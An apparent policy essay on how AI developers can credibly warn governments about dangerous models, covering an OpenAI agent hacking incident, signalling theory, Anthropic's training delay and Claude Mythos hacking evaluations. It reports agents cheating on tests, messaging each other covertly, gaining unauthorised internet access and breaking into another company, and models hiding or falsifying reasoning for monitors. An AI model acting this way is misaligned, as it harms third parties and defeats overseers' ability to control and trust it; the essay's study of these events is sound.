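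The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can hack real companies, but it is more ambiguous as evidence about control, because OpenAI had told the models to attack things and had turned off protections that its customers' versions have. HRD's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reports one critic's view that OpenAI hadn't built a secure enough test environment. If that view is right, the remedy is a better test environment rather than slower AI development.

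Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, thought the problem might go deeper, because the agents had also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), he compared them to a pupil who cheats in every class, not just computer class. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. It reports that cheating of this kind had become more common during training, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up, since 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Yet some agents recognised that the hacking was wrong and refused to take part.

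OpenAI also found that the model can be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is reassuring about any single use, but companies run models an enormous number of times. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 cases.

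### Whether misbehaviour makes developers stop

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that we shouldn't be confident that an escape attempt would persuade a company to withdraw a dangerous model, according to a summary of his view by the podcast Consistently Candid (*#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*). A company might carry on because it has customers and close rivals, and because there is nearly always a less alarming explanation, such as a strange prompt, a badly designed test or a fault that more training will fix. Officials will see less of the evidence than the developer does, so if the developer can explain it away, they can too.

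OpenAI reacted more strongly than this argument might suggest. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

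But OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The model it locked away was a prototype it had never intended to release, whereas Shlegeris had in mind the harder case of withdrawing a product that people were paying for.

Events in the weeks before the incident support him more. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team fixed the affected system and let the tests resume. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the messages or understand their importance. Failing to pass on a warning is somewhat different from dismissing one. But the company took drastic action only after its agents had broken into another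 company, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.

People who study such warnings disagree about how much to expect from them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post, concludes that quite possibly no incident will produce an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the July incident, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. If Cotra is right, developers can't assume that better evidence will come later and will have to make their case with staged tests and an incident that people can still explain away.

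### Designing the test

To make its evidence harder to dismiss, a developer should decide in advance how many runs to do, report all of them, and show an ordinary run next to the worst one. A model that misbehaves in 2 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A patient researcher will therefore usually get a frightening recording, which is real but leaves out the other 49 runs.

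The importance of a model's success rate depends on the danger. A hacker can try the same attack many times and needs to succeed only once, so a model that finds a serious flaw in one attempt out of 50 is still a serious threat. A novice following laboratory instructions that are wrong 49 times out of 50 is much worse off, because he probably can't tell which set is correct.

The comparison without the model needs as much care. People in the comparison group should have internet access, the same amount of time and similar training, as in the RAND trial. Those with the model should practice using it first, or the trial may understate what a determined user could do. For hacking, skilled people with ordinary tools should try the same target. If they find the flaw in an afternoon, officials learn little about the model beyond the fact that it was tested on badly made software.

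Officials will also want someone other than the developer to check the result. After the July incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises independently investigating what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical forum post, points out that this outside report, from METR, quoted the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none, although OpenAI's accompanying blog post did quote some.

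An investigation like this explains one past event. To replicate a demonstration, an evaluator needs access to the model itself, so that it can rerun the test with its own prompts and see whether the result holds. Keeping an untouched copy of the model is useful for this. A rerun can also show that a demonstration relied on one lucky recording, so a developer has good reason to invite the evaluator before inviting officials.

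A working attack or a complete set of laboratory instructions would settle many doubts, but either is too dangerous to bring to a briefing. Casagrande gave the Senate forum only a summary of what he could say in public. The developer can report a software flaw privately to the maintainers, who can then confirm it, as OpenAI did with flaws its agents had used. Biology has no equivalent of a maintainer who can fix the problem and confirm that it was real.

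*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar private channel for AI capabilities in general. A government coordinator would receive reports from developers and others, then pass the important ones to the agencies able to respond, ideally well before the public heard about them. The paper assumes that good tests exist, but acknowledges that people disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough to report. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought the existing definitions were too vague.

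Secret testing by governments can also look like weapons development, because a laboratory that checks whether an AI model can help make a weapon resembles one that is making a weapon. When the United States planned classified biological tests of AI models in 2024, it had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). A foreign government might make that mistake anyway, and the developer eventually needs foreign governments to join in.

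A sensible compromise is to let a few cleared specialists see everything and give senior officials the success rates, the comparison with people who didn't have the model, and the specialists' judgement. The officials then have to trust the specialists because they can't check the evidence themselves, so a government that has lost its specialists will struggle to assess it.

### What has moved officials

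Casagrande's box alarmed the White House. Bloomberg describes it as a stunt that alerted officials to the danger, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed helping non-experts make biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI. Many people were giving warnings that year, so it is hard to say how much of this he caused.

The effect also depended on who was in office. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. The White House had built a biodefence team of as many as 30 people by the end of Biden's term, but staffing cuts early in the new administration depleted that expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026 officials were trying to strengthen the safeguards again because they feared AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create. A developer may therefore have to persuade a government again after the administration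 changes.

Better numbers come from ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI. In late 2024 it began briefing British parliamentarians and asking them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Staffers and members of Parliament warned the group early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians and one in three had signed, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. A year later it had 125 signatures and had held more than 160 meetings. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza calculates that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment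 discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more curious or more worried about AI than their colleagues. The 125 who signed were about 9 percent of all parliamentarians in the United Kingdom, including those in the devolved legislatures. The higher rate in the second year doesn't prove that the evidence had improved. García Martínez says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made signing feel less risky.

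Signing a statement is also a much smaller step than slowing down an industry. The campaign has gone somewhat further. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, but Parliament hadn't considered it by May. ControlAI mostly met backbenchers. It had roughly one meeting with ministers over about fifteen months, while the AI industry and its supporters had at least 530.

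The American figures are less complete. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. lgonza counts only 18 members among them, and neither source gives the share who were persuaded.

ControlAI made little use of demonstrations in its British meetings. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on her, whereas a list of the scientists and chief executives who had said so got people's attention. Opinion polls and newspaper articles helped because they suggested that voters cared. She also used test results, including research by Apollo Research on models that scheme against their developers, but found that she had to explain how AI works first. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Watching a new model break into a computer might persuade someone like that more than a list of names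 would, but ControlAI didn't compare the two.

People disagree about whether to lead with extinction at all. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, argues that many people find the idea hard to act on. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. It also acknowledges ControlAI's success with parliamentarians, so leading with extinction may still work in a 45-minute meeting even if it fails with the public.

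Officials also have their own worries about AI. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, members raised concerns about chatbots handling sensitive government data and AI-made pornography using real people's likenesses, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its own moral conclusions. He might well respond to a demonstration of a model disobeying its developer by asking for a more obedient model before asking for slower development.

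A British parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask what they could do about it. Since then she has tried to bring up the next steps earlier in meetings. A developer with a paused model needs to do the same, and to explain why it wants a limit on everyone rather than just a patch for the flaw its model found.

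## Whether officials should believe a company with a stake

A company that tells officials its own model is dangerous has reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. It gains if the warning works as an advertisement, or if the resulting rules keep competitors out, since the cost of a licence or a safety test hardly matters to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but can put a newcomer out of business. But rules that delay its next model reduce its sales, and a frank account of what went wrong in testing can prompt lawsuits, worry customers and lead to restrictions on that company alone. The chemical maker DuPont faced similar questions about its motives when it came to support limits on the products that were thinning the ozone layer.

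The rule a company asks for is some evidence of which bias is stronger. Requiring a licence to train any model would burden small competitors most. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve binds the leader first, although it also protects the leader's position if the followers have to slow down too. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that a leading company gives up very little by asking for coordinated pacing.

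### The accusations of 2026

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and then helped lead the president's council of science advisers, repeatedly made the charge of self-interest. In July he said on a podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to efforts to label open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify, as products of intellectual property theft. American start-ups had built on one of these models, and he thought the label would discourage others from doing so. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it had an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, whether or not the theft occurred.

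Sacks attacked again within a day of Amodei's September 12 essay on pacing. He replied that the two companies were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He objected to what they wanted in return. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He also accused them of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). President Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI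 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

An older complaint is that Anthropic practises "doom marketing". Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains this as hyping the company's products as so good that they're bad. Bloomberg Law repeated the phrase on June 13 because Clark and Favaro's post about slowing AI had appeared only days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public.

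The timing looked awkward again in September, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. A week later, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before the share sale (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Karpf noted that the company was then boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

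Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they regulate. He said the company had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes examples he gave in November. Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of another model while it strengthened the monitoring.

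He also rejected the charge about liability. He wrote that AI companies should still pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, but was less impressed by the claim that Anthropic gives up money for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders can't see.

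The share sale is evidence both for and against the marketing theory. A company about to sell shares doesn't usually tell buyers that its industry should grow more slowly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the legal document for investors, that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. It also warned that safety measures might hurt revenue growth. Prospectuses routinely list many possible risks, so the revenue warning is weak evidence. The disclosure of the delay is stronger evidence because it is a statement of fact, and a company that misleads investors about facts can end up in court. If a company tells officials that its next model is too dangerous to train quickly, they can check whether it tells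 its shareholders the same thing.

### How far a warning should move an official

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is severely dangerous, and that a careful company would warn about 90 percent of dangerous models and mistakenly warn about 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the company would warn about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Half of its warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 10 to 50 percent.

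A company that wants the rules or the publicity might also warn about 60 percent of the harmless models. It would then give 540 false warnings and 90 true ones, so a warning should raise the official's estimate that a model is dangerous to only 14 percent. The table also includes a company that dislikes bad publicity and rarely says anything, and an independent test that wrongly flags about 5 percent of harmless models.

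| Source of the warning | Warns if the danger is severe | Warns if it isn't | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Company that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Company that loses from alarm | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |
| Independent test | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |

The rates are invented, but the comparison holds for similar ones. The warning is weaker evidence the more often the same company would have given it about a harmless model. Two officials who agree completely about the technology can therefore react very differently to a briefing because one of them thinks it is a sales pitch.

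A company's self-interest weakens its warning, but the warning still raises the official's estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 14 percent. At 10 percent, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm is more than ten times as great as the burden of the precaution. At 14 percent, the harm need only be more than seven times as great. The biased warning therefore changes the official's decision only if the ratio of harm to burden is between seven and ten, while a positive independent test changes it for any ratio between 1.5 and ten.

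An official who hears the biased warning and then sees a positive result from an independent test should raise their estimate to 75 percent, provided the test's errors are unrelated to the company's motives. If the company chose the tasks and this raised the false-alarm rate to 20 percent, a positive result without any warning would raise the estimate only from 10 to 33 percent.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such a message can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

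In their simplest case, the danger d is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the company knows it. The officials want rules whose strictness equals d, while the company wants strictness d + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. The officials can't trust an exact report of d, because if they did, the company would report d + b instead. The most the company can credibly do is tell them which broad range d falls in.

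Say there are two messages, "mild" for dangers below a cutoff c and "severe" for dangers above it. Officials who hear "mild" set the strictness at the middle of the lower range, c/2. Officials who hear "severe" set it at the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the company to use the messages honestly, it has to be indifferent between them when the danger is exactly c. This means that the strictness it wants, c + b, must lie halfway between the two responses:

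c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

Solving this gives c = 1/2 − 2b. The cutoff must be above zero, so b must be less than 1/4. If the bias is larger, the company's messages contain no information, and the officials do best to ignore them and set the strictness at 0.5.

Even a smaller bias greatly weakens the company's warning. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, so the company says "severe" 70 percent of the time. When it does, officials choose a strictness of 0.65, not much more than the 0.5 they would have chosen without a briefing. With b = 0.2, the company says "severe" 90 percent of the time, and officials respond with 0.55.

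A company that wants laxer rules than the officials do has a negative b. With b = −0.1, the cutoff rises to 0.7, and the officials respond to "severe" with 0.85. The word moves them much further than it would coming from a company equally biased toward stricter rules, because they know this company didn't want to say it. The effect of a developer's warning therefore depends heavily on whether officials think the developer would gain or lose from the limits it proposes.

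Nobody can measure the bias b for a real company, and the model describes only a single conversation. It therefore omits one reason to be honest. If a developer expects to brief the same officials every few months, one false alarm would make them doubt the next briefing. For any level of bias, the model also has an equilibrium in which officials ignore everything the company says, so the company has no reason to choose its words carefully. If officials already treat every warning as marketing, an honest developer has to show them evidence, because its word alone won't persuade them.

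### Evidence that officials can check

A developer does better if it can withhold a test result but can't forge one. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under the right conditions, the receiver then learns everything the sender knows. Suppose a developer wants strict rules and has measured its model's danger on the same scale from 0 to 1. If every such developer kept quiet, officials would guess 0.5. Developers with results above 0.5 would rather show them, so officials would infer that the silent ones were below 0.5 and guess 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show their results too, and so on, until officials took silence to mean no danger.

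Officials can treat silence as a sign of a bad result only if they know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that weak results can otherwise stay hidden. For example, if results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test, it can hide any result below about 0.41, and officials who hear nothing will guess 0.41. A developer with weak evidence therefore benefits from running few tests or being vague about which ones it ran.

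Secrecy also makes a developer's silence hard to interpret. The developer may have found nothing alarming, or it may have a result about biological weapons that it can't responsibly show to most officials. An official who doesn't know whether the developer wants strict or lax rules can't interpret its silence at all, because a developer that wanted lax rules would hide its worst results and show its most reassuring ones.

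A developer with hundreds of genuine results can also mislead people by choosing which ones to report. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades AI companies' documentation, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. A law requiring every frontier developer to run the same tests and report all the results would deal with much of this problem, and the risk assessments in Amodei's November outline are a step towards one. But a developer trying to persuade officials to pass such a law has to do so before those requirements exist.

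### What a pause has to cost

A developer can also support its warning by doing something that would make no sense if the warning were false. "Job Market Signaling", Michael Spence's 1973 paper, made this idea famous with the example of education. A degree can prove ability if getting one is too much trouble for people who lack that ability. A pause can work the same way only if a company with a safe model would lose more by pausing than it would gain by pretending the model was dangerous.

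Suppose strict rules would be worth $10 billion to the leading company because they would hold back its competitors, and a pause would make those rules 20 percentage points more likely. The pause is then worth $2 billion to the company even if its model is perfectly safe. If the pause also brings $500 million worth of good publicity, the company will pause whether or not there is any danger, unless pausing costs more than $2.5 billion.

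A company with a dangerous model also has to be able to afford the pause. It often can, because it gives up less. If a pause costs a company with a safe model $3 billion, and $2 billion of that is lost sales of the model, then a company whose model is too dangerous to sell loses only the other $1 billion. Only the company with the dangerous model will pause, so officials can tell the two apart.

Sacks was in effect demanding a costly signal when he told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing. The demand is reasonable, but a sincere company could refuse it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example in which things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. A company that believed these numbers would want everyone to slow down but would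 still refuse to stop alone. That refusal wouldn't prove the warning is fake, but officials can reasonably be wary of the belief behind it, since all developers would like to think they are the careful one and they can't all be right.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's actions in November 2026 are the closest thing to a test of this question. It delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier model development to alignment, security, monitoring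 and safeguards.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But by his account, no particular danger or incident prompted it, and the company says it acted to hold itself to a higher standard. So even if the delay is a believable signal, it is evidence that Anthropic is worried about training the next generation of models under its current safeguards, not that any existing model can do something terrible.

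Critics thought Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Amodei concedes in a footnote that smaller-scale research and development hasn't stopped and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

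This estimate measures how much later the danger arrives, but an official judging Anthropic's sincerity needs to know how much the company loses, because the strength of a costly signal depends on that loss. A company that releases a product six weeks late could lose many customers to a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI appears. The delay may therefore work better as evidence of sincerity than as a safety measure.

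Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one would have a bigger effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept to it until AI had taken over AI research. Lifland's median estimate is that the wait would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it whenever it becomes inconvenient, so most of its effect would come later and may never happen.

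Other critics wondered whether the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would normally be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt an insider to expose it. Officials could find out by asking for the training schedule from before the decision and records of how the company used its computers in November and December. They could also ask for similar evidence about the 100 employees, including the size of the teams they left, without which the number means little.

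Anthropic also lost less ground by pausing because safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, as a commenter pointed out. A company that stops for six weeks after its closest rival has stopped for nearly as long loses little of its relative position. ABC News also reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six months of work produces as much progress as a year did before. A complete six-week halt would take away three months of that progress, which would still leave the company ahead of its old pace.

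The publicity probably lowered the net cost too. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after a record share sale that raised $81 billion. Nobody has established that the essay caused the rise, and investors may already have known about the delay, because Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) had reported a delay of more than a month in October, probably the same one. But shareholders clearly had no strong objection to the announcement.

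Amodei's theory of how to influence the industry makes the signal harder to interpret. He says that people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, that rivals copy those practices once they start losing recruits, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. If he is right, caution attracts staff and customers, which is good for safety across the industry but also gives a company with no particular worries a commercial reason to look cautious.

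The delay and the staff moves deserve some weight. A company that only wanted publicity could have published the essay and kept the 100 employees where they were. But if pausing is meant to prove that the danger is extreme, six weeks with the research still running is far less than Anthropic could have done.

### Evaluators, rivals and employees

Officials don't have to rely on the company alone. On September 12, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says they are the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

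Evaluators inside the company can deal with the selection problem, because they see which tests it ran, including those it didn't publish. They could also confirm that pretraining had stopped. But Anthropic chose its evaluators and let them in voluntarily, whereas a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't remove him. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and an official who shares his doubts will consider its findings somewhat more credible than the company's own word but much less credible than an independent test. Requiring the government to pick or license the evaluators would help more than expanding the current evaluators' presence at the company.

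METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as before also shows that even independent evidence can be read in two ways. It would alarm officials worried about loss of control, but it might delight someone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares.

Agreement among rival companies is weaker evidence if they share a motive for agreeing. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public. If four companies each had the bias of the alarm-prone company in the table but reached their views separately, their warnings would raise an official's estimate from 10 to 36 percent. If they all spoke up because they would benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, only the first warning would count, and the estimate would stop at 14 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere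 in between. The companies compete fiercely, and one that is behind has little reason to endorse a limit that would keep it there, which makes its endorsement more credible. But a favourable post on social media requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to a date.

Employees who contradict their employers are more persuasive. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

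Anthropic had been a public company for five days. Staff who own its shares had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so they resemble the reluctant company in the table, whose rare warnings are the most credible. They also made specific claims that an evaluator could check. For instance, the sources told Axios that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy human monitors.

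There are still reasons to be careful with the report. The sources were anonymous, so officials can't tell how senior they were or how many had seen the tests themselves, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen is also a small number compared with the two companies' combined staff, although far more people had signed the milder July letter about pacing. A report that a company's secret models are far more powerful than anything on sale is, again, quite good for the company's reputation.

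The companies didn't deny it. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Officials could interview employees privately and protect them from retaliation. This would be much faster than setting up a new testing programme, and would give officials a source that the executives asking for the rules don't control.

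### The lawsuit over slowing together

On September 18, six days after the four leaders' statements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable because the products would improve more slowly than they would under competition.

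The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they point to the September 12 exchange and the July employee letter, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs read this as an early sign of coordination. It could equally be employees describing a prisoner's dilemma they hoped the government would solve.

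Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, even if it took no part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. His statement may have been meant to show good faith, but it could also help the plaintiffs. They still have to prove an agreement, and praising a competitor's essay is not the same as agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

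The plaintiffs don't dismiss the danger. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

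If the courts accept this distinction, a developer will be free to pause alone, the signal that costs it the most, and to ask for a rule, the signal that costs it the least. The legal risk will fall on the step in between, where rivals compare their evidence and agree to hold back together. Officials could learn a lot from that step, since several competitors who had all given up revenue because of what they saw in each other's test results would be much harder to dismiss than four executives posting on the same Saturday. But the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against this step until the government grants a waiver, so officials may have to act on the companies' warnings before they can get the best evidence of whether to believe them.

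## The Mythos briefings of 2026 and the order that followed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and briefed the US government about it. President Trump signed an order on early access to such models 56 days after the public announcement. This is the closest real case to the plan, but Anthropic was asking for help with defence at that point, not for a slowdown.

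In its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It also said that governments should help assess and reduce the risks, and that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". An official could easily have taken the second statement as a reason for American companies to speed up.

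The pause also applied only to the general release. Anthropic kept using the model internally, was preparing another one, and hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

### What the model could do

Anthropic published its technical evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). The researchers put the model in a sealed environment with a program's source code and asked it, more or less, to find a security flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to work overnight on a way to take over a computer remotely, and they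 had a working attack by morning.

The largest improvement was in writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. The ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this task, so other companies could expect their own models to acquire it soon.

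Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April because software maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, which it can use later to prove it had the document in April. The claim of thousands of serious flaws was also partly an extrapolation. Human experts had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. But Anthropic sent the experts the most severe findings first, so these reports may not be typical.

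### Independent tests and sceptics

The British government's AI Security Institute did the best public check of the model's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

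Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent could plausibly have produced that result. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, but a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later, according to Shah (2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

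The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models. It was reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April. CAISI said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement from its parent agency, NIST, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it didn't name the models or give results. The public couldn't tell whether its findings influenced the White House.

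Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The finding they cited most came from Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, who reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models anyone can download "recovered much of the same analysis" when tested on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells its own security product, so it also had a stake in the argument. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport collected similar criticism in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, including a researcher's observation that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features turned off and built on flaws Opus had already found.

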